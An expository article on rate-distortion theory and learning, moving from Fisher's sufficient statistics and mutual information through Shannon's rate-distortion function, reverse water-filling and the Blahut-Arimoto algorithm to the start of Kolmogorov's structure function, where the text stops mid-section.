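# Rate-distortion theory as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy in learning

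## Information and sufficient statistics, from 1922

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It gives the smallest number of bits needed to describe data within a given amount of error. A description's rate is the number of bits it uses per item, and its distortion is its average error under a measure fixed in advance. Lowering one generally raises the other. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, set out the idea in 1948.

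Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since used this trade-off to describe learning. A student who has worked through ten thousand examples can handle the next one by remembering something shorter than the full set, and so can a computer program. The complexity of what the learner keeps corresponds to the rate, and the learner's later mistakes correspond to the distortion. Writers in this field use "complexity" for three different quantities: the bits that a summary keeps about its data, the bits that the weights (adjustable numbers) in a trained neural network hold about its training examples, and the length of a model's description. The first meaning applies in classical statistics, the oldest source of the idea.

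The British statistician Ronald Fisher gave an exact criterion for how much detail a summary can drop without losing anything relevant. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wrote that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". A mass of figures too bulky for the mind should be replaced by a few quantities that contain "as much as possible, ideally the whole, of the relevant information". His criterion predates Shannon's work by a quarter of a century and doesn't depend on Shannon's measures, but those measures let us quantify what a summary keeps and loses, so it helps to introduce them first.

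### Measuring information with coins

The entropy of a random quantity X is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none.

Now suppose that a drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin blindly and tosses it once. Write θ for the coin and X for the result. Heads comes up with probability 3/4, which gives H(X) = 0.811 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|θ) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for a person who knows θ. The fair coin leaves 1 bit and the two-headed coin leaves 0, so the average is 0.5. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

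I(X;θ) = H(X) − H(X|θ) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so a person who sees the toss learns as much about the coin, 0.311 bits, as a person who sees the coin learns about the toss. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

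D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The relative entropy, or divergence, from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. The divergence from a fair coin to a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads is 0.208 bits. In the other direction it is 0.189 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, notes that entropy is a special case of mutual information, which is a special case of relative entropy. Entropy is the information that X has about itself, I(X;X). Mutual information is the divergence from the joint distribution of X and θ to the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the drawer, it is the average divergence from each coin to the 3/4 mixture. The divergence is 0.208 bits for the fair coin and 0.415 bits for the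 two-headed one, which gives a mean of 0.311 bits, as before.

Three quantities form a Markov chain A → B → C when C depends on A only through B. Let a witness report the toss over a bad telephone line, so that the report T comes out wrong one time in ten whichever coin it was. Then θ → X → T is a Markov chain. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(T;θ) ≤ I(X;θ).

No processing of the data can add information about where they came from. Here the bad line cuts the information from 0.311 bits to 0.147. Summarizing data is a form of processing, so the inequality also applies to summaries. The interesting cases are those in which the two sides are equal.

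### Fisher's criterion

In Fisher's usage, a statistic is any quantity calculated from a sample, and a parameter is an unknown number θ that describes the population. A statistic T is sufficient for θ if, given the value of T, the distribution of every other statistic does not depend on θ. Someone who knew T but had lost the data could then, without knowing θ, randomly generate a replacement data set with the right distribution, because the lost data contained no information about θ beyond what T provides.

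Fisher came to the idea of sufficiency by comparing two ways to estimate the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) population. One is to average the absolute deviations from the mean, and the other is to average their squares and take the square root. Both give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but an observer who uses absolute deviations needs 14 per cent more observations to be as accurate as one who uses squares. Fisher showed that the estimate based on squares captures all the information in the sample about the spread. According to Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Sufficient Statistics*, Fisher noticed this property in 1920 and named it two years later.

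Checking the definition directly is hopeless, since one would have to compare T with an infinite number of other statistics, as Fisher himself complained. The factorisation theorem removes the difficulty. Jerzy Neyman proved a version in 1935, Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage generalised it in 1949, and Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, stated it in the form now usual. T is sufficient if and only if the probability (or density) of the data splits into two factors,

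p_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) · h(x),

so that θ meets the data only through T. For n tosses of a coin with bias θ, a sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Only k appears there, so the count of heads is sufficient.

Fisher's remedy was the method of maximum likelihood, which picks the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. He believed that it would always lead to a sufficient statistic but admitted that he had no rigorous proof. According to Shalizi's notebook, the modern position is that the maximum-likelihood estimate is not always sufficient, although under fairly general conditions one can compute it from any sufficient statistic.

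Soon after Shannon's work, Kullback and Leibler (1951) gave sufficiency an information-theoretic form in *On information and sufficiency*. They introduced their divergence for this purpose, measuring it between the distributions implied by two candidate values of the parameter. Replacing the data with a statistic never increases the divergence, and leaves it unchanged if and only if the statistic is sufficient for telling the two values apart. For nine tosses, the divergence between a fair coin and one with a 3/4 chance of heads is 9 × 0.208 = 1.87 bits, whether it is computed from the full sequences or from the counts of heads.

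Mutual information enters once θ has a prior, that is, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes about θ before seeing the data. Verdú credits the suggestion to the statistician Dennis Lindley, and Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, developed the underlying measure. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the result as an equivalence: T is sufficient if and only if

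I(T;θ) = I(X;θ) for every prior on θ.

The equality must hold for every prior because, if a statistician is already certain that the coin is fair, both sides are zero even for a worthless T. The link to Kullback and Leibler is that mutual information is defined as a divergence. *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* makes this link exact by showing that T is sufficient in the Bayesian sense if and only if the pair (T, θ) is sufficient for deciding whether X and θ have their actual joint distribution or are independent.

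### The coarsest sufficient summary

The complete data set is always a sufficient statistic, so sufficiency alone does not guarantee compression. Lehmann and Scheffé looked for the sufficient statistic that reduces the data the most. They treated each statistic as a way of dividing the possible samples into cells, one for each value of the statistic. Nine coin tosses have 512 possible sequences, so keeping the whole sequence gives 512 cells. Recording the number of heads in the first four tosses and, separately, in the last five is also sufficient, and gives 5 × 6 = 30 cells. Recording only the total number of heads gives 10 cells.

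Lehmann and Scheffé called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Each of its cells is a union of cells of any other sufficient statistic, so its partition is the coarsest that loses no information about θ. They also proved that a minimal sufficient statistic exists whenever the data are lists of real numbers whose distributions have densities. According to lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, two samples x and y belong in the same cell of the minimal partition exactly when the ratio p_θ(x)/p_θ(y) does not depend on θ. For the coin, this ratio is θ/(1−θ) raised to the power k(x) − k(y), which is free of θ only if the two counts are equal. The count of heads is therefore minimal, and merging any of its ten cells would lose information.

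*Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) formulates the minimal sufficient statistic as the summary T of the data X that minimises I(X;T) among all summaries that keep the full information about the target. The complexity of the summary is I(X;T), the number of bits it keeps about the data.

### Nine tosses, in bits

Let the bias θ have a uniform prior, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, and toss the coin nine times. Averaging over the prior, a particular sequence with k heads has probability

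∫₀¹ θᵏ(1−θ)⁹⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(9−k)!/10! = 1/(10·C(9,k)),

where C(9,k) is the number of sequences with k heads. Multiplying by C(9,k) gives 1/10 for each count from 0 to 9. All ten counts are equally likely, and the entropy of the count is

H(T) = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

Recovering the sequence from the count also requires the order of the heads and tails. All orders with the same count are equally likely, whatever θ is, so specifying the order takes log₂ C(9,k) bits.

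| Heads | Sequences for each count | Bits to specify the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 5.17 |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 6.39 |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 6.98 |

Each row has probability 1/5 and the average of the last column is 4.34 bits. The whole sequence therefore has an entropy of H(X) = 3.32 + 4.34 = 7.66 bits.

Most of this is noise as far as θ is concerned. For a person who knows θ, the average uncertainty about one toss is the coin's entropy averaged over the prior, and that integral comes to 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits. Nine independent tosses leave 6.49 bits. Hence

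I(X;θ) = 7.66 − 6.49 = 1.17 bits.

For the count, the same person is spared the 4.34 bits of order, so the uncertainty that remains is 6.49 − 4.34 = 2.15 bits, and

I(T;θ) = 3.32 − 2.15 = 1.17 bits.

The count takes less than half as many bits as the sequence and contains exactly as much information about the bias. That information is still only a little over a third of the count's bits. The other 2.15 bits come from chance variation in the count between runs of nine tosses with the same coin, and no sufficient statistic can remove them.

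The figure of 1.17 bits depends on the uniform prior, which goes back to Thomas Bayes and which Fisher attacked as "extremely arbitrary". One could equally measure the bias by an angle φ with sin φ = 2θ − 1 and take all angles as equally likely, which leads to different conclusions from the same tosses. With that prior, the calculation gives 1.46 bits. The sequence and the count give the same amount of information about the bias under any prior, because sufficiency depends only on the model of the coin.

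Sufficiency depends on the model being right. Cook, in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, warns students that a sufficient statistic doesn't help test the model under which it is sufficient. Five heads followed by four tails would make most people doubt that the tosses were independent. A statistician who had kept only "five heads" would have no such reason for doubt, because the evidence was in the 4.34 bits of information about the order of the tosses.

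### When a summary can stay the same size

The count of heads is a single number however many tosses there are, but its entropy grows slowly with the number of tosses. With a uniform prior, the entropy is log₂(n+1) bits for n tosses, or about 10 bits for a thousand. In the mid-1930s, Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently asked which families of distributions allow a sufficient summary with a fixed number of components. Later writers tend to cite Koopman's paper, *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936).

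The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem has three conditions. The observations are independent draws from one distribution. The densities are smooth and the summary varies continuously with the data. And the support, meaning the set of values that can occur, is the same for every θ. If under these conditions there is a sufficient statistic whose number of components, d, stays fixed as the sample grows, then the distributions form an exponential family:

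p_θ(x) = h(x) exp[η₁(θ)t₁(x) + … + η_d(θ)t_d(x) − A(θ)].

The converse follows from multiplying n such densities together. The exponents add, so the part of the product that involves θ depends on the data only through d sums, the totals of t₁, …, t_d over the sample. Without the continuity condition the theorem would be empty, because one could interleave the decimal digits of a thousand measurements into a single real number and present that as a one-component summary.

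The normal distribution satisfies the theorem. The logarithm of its density is a quadratic in x, so the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares contain all the sample's information about the mean and the variance, whatever the sample size.

The Cauchy distribution is outside the exponential families, and Fisher had already described how badly the sample mean can fail on it. Fix a point at unit distance from a straight line and draw lines through the point in random directions. Their crossings with the straight line have density 1/(π[1+(x−m)²]), where m is the foot of the perpendicular from the point. The average of 100 crossings has the same distribution as a single crossing, so it is no more accurate as an estimate of m. The median does work, with a standard error of π/(2√n) in large samples, but it is not sufficient. In the ratio test, each sample's density is a constant divided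 by a product of quadratics in m. Two such densities are proportional only if the products have the same roots, which means that the two samples contain the same numbers. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the full list of observations sorted by size, which discards only the order in which they arrived.

The third condition, that the support not depend on the parameter, is also needed. Lehmann and Scheffé showed that for numbers spread uniformly over an interval of length 1 centred on an unknown θ, the smallest and largest observations form a minimal sufficient statistic. If these are 3.1 and 3.9, then θ lies between 3.4 and 3.6, and no observation in between can narrow that range or favour one part of it. Two numbers therefore suffice for any sample size, although this is not an exponential family. The theorem does not apply because the support moves with θ. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy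 (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write that only exponential families avoid a summary that grows with the sample. As a general statement, this is slightly too strong because it leaves out the condition on the support.

Even with its conditions in place, the theorem seems to be a problem for learning by summarising. In a 1988 symposium paper that Cook quotes, Persi Diaconis described a kind of paradox. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, and the theorem seems to rule this out unless nature follows special laws that nobody believes in. Diaconis offered two ways around this. The summary can grow with the data, or it can hold approximately as much information as the data.

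*KPD is a weak obstruction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, challenges the theorem's importance more directly. It uses a definition favoured by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, under which a summary T(D) of data D is sufficient for judging a proposition A if the probability of A given T(D) equals the probability of A given D. This definition does not require independent draws. If the order of the data is irrelevant to A, one can replace n observations with their n power sums (the total of the values, the total of their squares, and so on up to nth powers) and lose only the order. If A depends on just the first few power sums, those few are a summary of fixed size, even without assuming an exponential family. The essay attributes the theorem's restriction to the independence condition, since the usual proofs take the logarithm of a product of separate probabilities and so force everything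 into sums. John Wentworth had already relaxed the same condition in a generalised theorem of 2021.

The argument is sound, but the compression comes entirely from its assumption. Without it, there are as many power sums as observations, and the author concedes that sufficiency alone does not solve the problem of compression. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem still rules out a short sufficient summary for independent Cauchy observations. The essay does show that more models have short sufficient summaries than the theorem covers. It constructs some in which the observations are identically distributed but depend on one another, including models with the heavy tails that are common in nature and that the standard route to exponential families does not produce. This approach also has limits. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, if order is irrelevant in sequences of any length, the model is a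 mixture of models with independent draws, and the author accepts that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois restriction then applies again. Order also matters in much real data. In the author's example, nobody can tell whether a photograph contains a cat after its pixels are shuffled.

### All or nothing

Sufficiency has only two outcomes, pass and fail. A summary of the nine tosses that lumps four heads together with five fails, and so does a summary that records nothing. Fisher also had a graded measure, efficiency, which is the share of the available information that a statistic uses in large samples. The median of a Cauchy sample has an efficiency of 8/π², or about 81 per cent. According to the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), the last section of Kullback and Leibler's paper covers a case with four categories of outcome, in which a statistician has to use a non-sufficient statistic and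 wants the best one. These measures rank summaries by how much information they lose, but don't account for the space that a shorter summary saves. A statistician therefore cannot use them to decide whether making a summary much shorter is worth losing a hundredth of a bit about θ.

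## Shannon's rate-distortion function, 1948 to 1972

Shannon's theory of lossy description relates the length of a summary to its error, which sufficiency does not. A voltage can take infinitely many values, so writing one down exactly takes infinitely many binary digits, and no real channel can carry them. In the last part of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon remarked that this "evades the real issue", since engineers only need a message to arrive within a certain tolerance. He therefore asked how many bits per second a source requires at a given tolerance.

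This calls for a distortion measure d(x, x̂), which measures how bad it is to receive x̂ when the sender meant x. Shannon argued that any reasonable way of grading a communication system amounts to averaging such a function over the messages, if the messages are long and the source is statistically regular. His examples included squared error, absolute error, and the share of symbols received incorrectly. For speech he suggested the share of words a listener misinterprets, which one would have to find by experiment.

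Shannon treated the subject briefly in 1948 and worked it out in detail in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959), for sources that produce letters from a finite alphabet. He showed that each pairing of a source with a distortion measure has a function R(D), the "equivalent rate" of the source when the average distortion may be as high as D. If a channel has a capacity of C bits per second, it can transmit at most C/R(D) letters per second at that distortion, and codes that treat long blocks of letters together can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

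### The definition

Let X be an item from a source with distribution p(x), and let X̂ be its reproduction. A noisy mapping p(x̂|x) gives the probability of each reproduction for each item. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂) over all mappings p(x̂|x) with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D,

where E stands for the average. "Complexity" here means the rate.

R(D) never rises as D grows, since a looser tolerance only adds mappings to choose from. It is also convex: the curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, because a sender can always reach that line by using one code for some items and another for the rest.

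The randomness in p(x̂|x) is a device for calculation. An actual compressor can be deterministic, and p(x̂|x) still describes the statistics of its errors. As Shannon noted in 1948, the noise in the recovered message then comes from a kind of rounding by the sender, not from the channel.

### Why the answer is a mutual information

Suppose the sender waits for n independent items and describes them as one block. Sender and receiver share a codebook, a numbered list of M possible reproductions of a block. The sender finds an entry close enough to the actual block and transmits its number, which takes log₂ M bits. The problem is to find the smallest M that still lets the sender find a close enough entry.

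Take one mapping with expected distortion D. When n is large, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^(nH(X)) typical sequences, in which each letter occurs about as often as its probability predicts. For any one codeword, about 2^(nH(X|X̂)) of these sequences pair up with it in the proportions that the mapping prescribes, and their average distortion from the codeword is close to D. One codeword covers only that many sequences, so covering them all takes at least

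2^(nH(X)) / 2^(nH(X|X̂)) = 2^(nI(X;X̂))

codewords.

Shannon showed that choosing the codewords at random does almost as well. If one draws them with the letter frequencies that the mapping gives to X̂, a single codeword covers a given typical sequence with probability of about 2^(−nI). With 2^(n(I+ε)) codewords, where ε is any small positive number, the probability that all of them miss is about

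(1 − 2^(−nI))^(2^(n(I+ε))) ≈ exp(−2^(nε)),

which vanishes as n grows. Good codebooks therefore exist, and most random ones are good, though the argument does not provide a convenient one.

The counting bound concerns a single mapping, so it does not exclude codes that behave like no single mapping. A short chain of inequalities rules out such codes below R(D) bits per item. If the sender uses r bits per item, the reproduction of a block of n items is a function of nr bits, so it contains at most nr bits of information about the original. Because the items are independent, this information is at least the sum of the information about each item. The information about item i is at least R(Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is that item's distortion, and because R is convex, the average of the R(Dᵢ) is at least R(D). Therefore r ≥ R(D) for every code, whatever its block length.

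### A coin and a normal distribution

For a fair coin, with the share of wrong tosses as the distortion,

R(D) = 1 − H(D) for D up to 1/2,

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The formula follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses, and about 2^(nH(D)) of them differ from a given codeword in at most a fraction D of places. Since H(0.11) = 0.50, a sender who may get 11 per cent of the tosses wrong needs only half a bit per toss. A thousand tosses then take about 500 bits, with 110 errors. The obvious way to save half the bits is to transmit 500 tosses and let the receiver guess the others, and that leads to 250 errors on average.

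The saving depends on describing many tosses together, but it appears even with short blocks. Error-correcting codes make good small codebooks. Richard Hamming's code for blocks of seven has 16 codewords, and each of the 128 possible sequences either is a codeword or differs from exactly one codeword in a single place. The sender transmits four bits to identify that codeword. One sequence in eight is reproduced exactly and the others have one error, so on average 1/8 of the tosses are wrong. The table compares this code with a majority vote over three tosses and with Marcel Golay's code for blocks of 23.

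| Tosses in a block | Bits sent | Bits per toss | Tosses wrong | R(D) at that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 25% | 0.189 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.571 | 12.5% | 0.456 |
| 23 | 12 | 0.522 | 12.4% | 0.459 |

The excess over Shannon's limit falls from 0.145 bits per toss to 0.063.

For a normal (Gaussian) source with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ²,

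and zero beyond that, because a receiver who always guesses the mean already achieves σ². Shannon proved the equivalent formula for white noise in 1948. The main step is that, among all errors with mean square D, a Gaussian error leaves the receiver with the most uncertainty about X, and therefore costs the sender the fewest bits. Each extra bit quarters the squared error. With a variance of 4, one bit per number brings the error down to 1, two bits to 0.25, and three to 0.0625.

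Encoding long blocks of numbers together reduces the error here too, even though the numbers are independent. A sender who uses one bit for a single Gaussian number can do no better than transmit whether it is above or below the mean. The receiver's best guess is then 0.80σ from the mean on that side, which gives a mean squared error of 0.36σ². With long blocks, the error can approach 0.25σ² at the same rate of one bit per number.

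Shannon also proved that, at a given distortion D, a Gaussian source needs the highest rate of any source with the same variance, so ½ log₂(σ²/D) is an upper limit on the rate for any source with variance σ². Replacing σ² with the variance of a Gaussian that has the same entropy as the source gives a lower limit. For numbers spread evenly over an interval, the two limits are only a quarter of a bit apart, so the Gaussian formula is a fair guide to many sources whose exact curve nobody has calculated.

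### Reverse water-filling

Data usually have several components, some more variable than others. Take two independent Gaussian components with variances 4 and 1, and let D be their total squared error. If the separate errors are D₁ and D₂, the rate is

½ log₂(4/D₁) + ½ log₂(1/D₂).

Allowing slightly more error in a component saves 1/(2 ln 2 · Dᵢ) bits per unit of added error. This saving depends on the component's current error, Dᵢ, and not on its variance. If the two errors differ, moving some error from the larger to the smaller lowers the rate, so the best split makes them equal. The exception is a component whose error has reached its variance, because it already needs no bits.

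If each variance is a column standing in water of depth μ, the submerged part of the column is that component's error. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) restates the classical rule that only components with variances above the water level receive bits.

| Total distortion | Water level μ | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
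| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a total distortion of 1, giving each component an error in proportion to its variance takes 2.32 bits, while the best description takes 2. At a total distortion of 2, the best description drops the weaker component altogether. For learning, this means that when few bits are available, the best summary omits the minor components completely and uses its bits on the major ones, rather than being uniformly vague.

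The same rule holds for some more complicated data. *PrismQuant* (2026) considers items drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, each with its own set of variances. If sender and receiver both know which cluster an item belongs to, one water level is optimal for all the components of all the clusters, because a cluster's probability multiplies both its rate and its distortion and so cancels when the two are compared.

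### The multiplier as a price

Few sources have a simple formula for R(D). The general method is to replace the limit on distortion with a charge for it, and to minimise

F = I(X;X̂) + β E[d(X,X̂)]

over all mappings. The number β, a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of distortion. Setting the derivative of F with respect to p(x̂|x) to zero shows that, for each x, the sum log[p(x̂|x)/p(x̂)] + βd(x,x̂) has the same value for every reproduction in use. It follows that

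p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) exp[−βd(x,x̂)] / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reproductions become exponentially rarer as their distortion increases. (The formula uses natural logarithms, so β is in units of 1/ln 2 = 1.44 bits.)

At the minimum, a very small change in the mapping leaves F unchanged, so any change in the rate must cancel β times the change in distortion. This gives

dR/dD = −β.

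For the fair coin at 11 per cent errors, the slope is −log₂(0.89/0.11) = −3.02 bits, so reproducing one more toss in a hundred correctly takes about 0.03 more bits per toss. For a Gaussian component, β equals 1/(2D). The components share the same β, so all those that receive bits have the same error, which is the common water level. Some authors describe β as the negative reciprocal of the slope, which is correct for a graph with distortion on the vertical axis and rate on the horizontal axis.

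Shannon derived an equivalent exponential formula in 1948 but wrote that such formal solutions "seem to be of little value" because they were so hard to evaluate. The formula is hard to evaluate because p(x̂), on the right-hand side, depends on the mapping one is trying to find.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, found a way round this by writing the rate-distortion function as a double minimum. Let q be any trial distribution over the reproductions. The average KL divergence from p(x̂|x) to q is never less than I(X;X̂), and equals it when q is the distribution of reproductions that the mapping really produces. One can therefore minimise over the mapping and over q in turn:

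1. With q fixed, set p(x̂|x) = q(x̂) exp[−βd(x,x̂)] / Z(x).
2. With the mapping fixed, set q(x̂) = Σ p(x) p(x̂|x).

Neither step can increase F, and Csiszar (1974) proved that for a finite set of reproductions the procedure converges to a point on the rate-distortion curve. The algorithm is also named after Suguru Arimoto because he and Blahut independently found a similar method for computing channel capacity in the same year. According to *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity Achieving Input Distributions* (2022), only Blahut gave the rate-distortion version.

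Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, each wrongly reproduced toss counts as a distortion of 1, and β = ln 9, so that exp(−β) = 1/9. Heads and tails start out equally likely in q. For a toss that came up heads, step 1 gives the reproduction "heads" a weight of 0.5 and "tails" a weight of 0.5/9, which become probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For a toss that came up tails, these probabilities are swapped. Step 2 then sets the probability of heads in q to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

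In the second round, a toss of heads has weights of 0.7 and 0.3/9, so the mapping reproduces it correctly with probability 0.955. A toss of tails has weights of 0.3 and 0.7/9, so the probability is 0.794. The share of heads in the output rises to 0.767.

| Round | Share of heads in q at the start | Rate (bits) | Distortion | F (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.100 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.399 | 0.086 | 0.670 |
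| 3 | 0.767 | 0.371 | 0.091 | 0.661 |
| Limit | 0.8125 | 0.342 | 0.100 | 0.659 |

The first and last mappings both have an error rate of 10 per cent, but the last uses 17 per cent fewer bits because it distributes the errors unevenly. In the limit, 32.5 per cent of tails come out as heads and only 2.5 per cent of heads come out as tails. The best compressed description of a biased source therefore exaggerates its bias, and here 81 per cent of the reproductions are heads, compared with 75 per cent of the source.

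Each run yields one point on the curve, which the user selects by its slope rather than its distortion. To draw the whole curve, the user repeats the calculation for many values of β. The user also has to supply the list of allowed reproductions. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that the algorithm finds the best way to assign items to given representatives, and that choosing the representatives as well is a harder problem that in general has no unique solution.

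### Estimating the curve with neural networks

A bigger limitation is that the algorithm works through a table of probabilities. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with ten shades of grey, the table needs 10⁷⁸⁴ rows. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that replace the table with neural networks trained on samples from the source. The computation these methods need grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

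Variational methods restrict the distributions to a convenient family, often Gaussians, and minimise F within it. Because the true optimum may lie outside the family, the result is an upper bound on the curve. Other methods train one network to estimate the mutual information and another to lower it, which tends to make training unstable. Dual methods use the exponential formula to eliminate the mapping. This leaves −E[log Σ q(x̂) exp(−βd(X,x̂))], which they minimise by training a network that generates reproductions.

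Wu and colleagues tested one method of each kind on a five-dimensional Gaussian source, whose exact curve is known. All three estimates had the right shape, but only the variational one stayed accurate at high rates. The other two methods average exponentials. At high rates, nearly all of that average comes from the rare randomly generated reproductions that land close to a given item, and a sample of ordinary size contains too few of them. The test also favoured the variational method because the best reproductions of a Gaussian source are themselves Gaussian. This isn't guaranteed for real images, and the survey warns that the bounds can then be loose.

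### When the target is hidden

In all of these examples, the receiver reconstructs X itself. In 1962, Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov studied a problem in which the sender observes X but the receiver's error is measured against a hidden variable Y. This indirect problem is closer to learning, because a learner summarises its data to estimate something else.

Dobrushin and Tsybakov reduced the indirect problem to the ordinary one. The receiver's guess ŷ depends on Y only through X, so one can average over Y first and define a new distortion measure

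d̄(x,ŷ) = E[d(Y,ŷ) | X = x],

the expected error of the guess ŷ for someone who has seen x. R(D) for the source X under d̄ is then the answer. Witsenhausen (1980), in *Indirect rate distortion problems*, showed that the reduction follows at once from a simple principle about conditional averages, and extended it to more general situations.

Suppose that Y is the result of a fair coin toss and that X is what the sender hears over a telephone line that gets the result wrong one time in ten. A receiver who guesses X is wrong about Y with probability 0.1, and one who guesses the opposite is wrong with probability 0.9. If the receiver's guess differs from X in a fraction δ of tosses, the total error is 0.1 + 0.8δ, so it cannot fall below 10 per cent however many bits the sender uses. With half a bit per toss, the smallest possible δ is 0.11 and the total error is 18.8 per cent. A sender who saw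 the coin directly could achieve the same error with 0.30 bits per toss.

Under squared error the new measure splits into two parts:

d̄(x,ŷ) = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − ŷ)².

The first part is the uncertainty about Y that no code can reduce. The second is the ordinary squared error in describing E[Y|X], the best estimate of Y from the data. The sender therefore loses nothing by estimating Y first and then compressing the estimate. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) uses this result to derive limits for non-Gaussian sources. For a Gaussian Y of variance 1, seen through Gaussian noise of variance 1, the estimate is X/2, with variance 0.5. One bit reduces the error in describing the estimate to 0.125, and adding the 0.5 that no code can reduce gives a total of 0.625.

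The sender needs the distribution of Y given X to calculate d̄, but a learner rarely has it. One neural method in Wu and colleagues' survey trains a network on paired samples of X and Y to predict the error of each guess, then uses those predictions in place of d̄.

### What R(D) does not count

R(D) does not include the length of the codebook's description, which is a separate kind of complexity. A random codebook for describing a thousand fair coin tosses at half a bit per toss has 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, a number with 151 digits, and both parties must have it before the first message. Leaving out the codebook may be reasonable for a telephone company that reuses one design for decades, but it is a serious omission for a learner, because the codebook depends on the statistics of the source, which the learner has to find out.

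The theorem also sets no limit on computing time. The sender in Shannon's proof searches the whole list for a suitable entry. Practical codes such as Hamming's have a structure that makes the search quick, but they usually need a higher rate.

R(D) is also a limit for infinitely long blocks. A block of n items needs a higher rate, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The constant of proportionality depends on how much the items vary in difficulty and how rarely the error may exceed D. By this approximation, if the error may exceed D in one block out of a hundred, a block of 100 Gaussian numbers needs about 0.24 bits per number above the limit, and a block of 10,000 needs about 0.02. *On the Second-Order Achievabilities of Indirect Quadratic Lossy Source Coding* (2024) derives bounds on the corresponding term for the indirect problem.

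The most important gap for a theory of learning is that rate-distortion theory gives no basis for choosing the distortion measure, so the user must supply it. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, water-filling dropped the weaker component first. If errors in that component matter nine times as much, the weighted variances are 4 and 9, and water-filling drops the other component first. Tishby and colleagues called an arbitrary choice of distortion function an arbitrary selection of features. They gave the example of speech, where a transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps the words but loses the speaker's voice. They proposed deriving the distortion from a target variable, using the KL divergence between predictions of that variable.

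Rate and distortion are both averages over everything the source might produce. A single photograph or novel has no such average. In 1974, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a curve for individual objects.

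## Rate-distortion for a single object, from 1974

Kolmogorov's curve is defined for a single string of bits, x, and uses no probabilities. It relates the complexity of a model, which in this section means the length of its description, to the amount of x that the model leaves unexplained. De Rooij and Vitányi question, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, whether the objects people compress come from a single distribution, or from any distribution at all.

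### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has a short program that stores only the pattern and the count. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a complexity below n − c. For c = 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

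K(x) depends on the computer that runs the programs, but switching from one universal computer to another changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This is because a program written for one will run on the other if a fixed-length interpreter precedes it. For a string of a few dozen bits, the constant can be larger than K(x), so the theory deals with long strings. Most of its theorems hold up to an error proportional to log n, where n is the length of x.

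### The structure function

Kolmogorov used finite sets of strings as models. A set A that contains x narrows it down to |A| possibilities, and log₂|A| more bits are enough to pick it out. The structure function gives the best result for each length of model:

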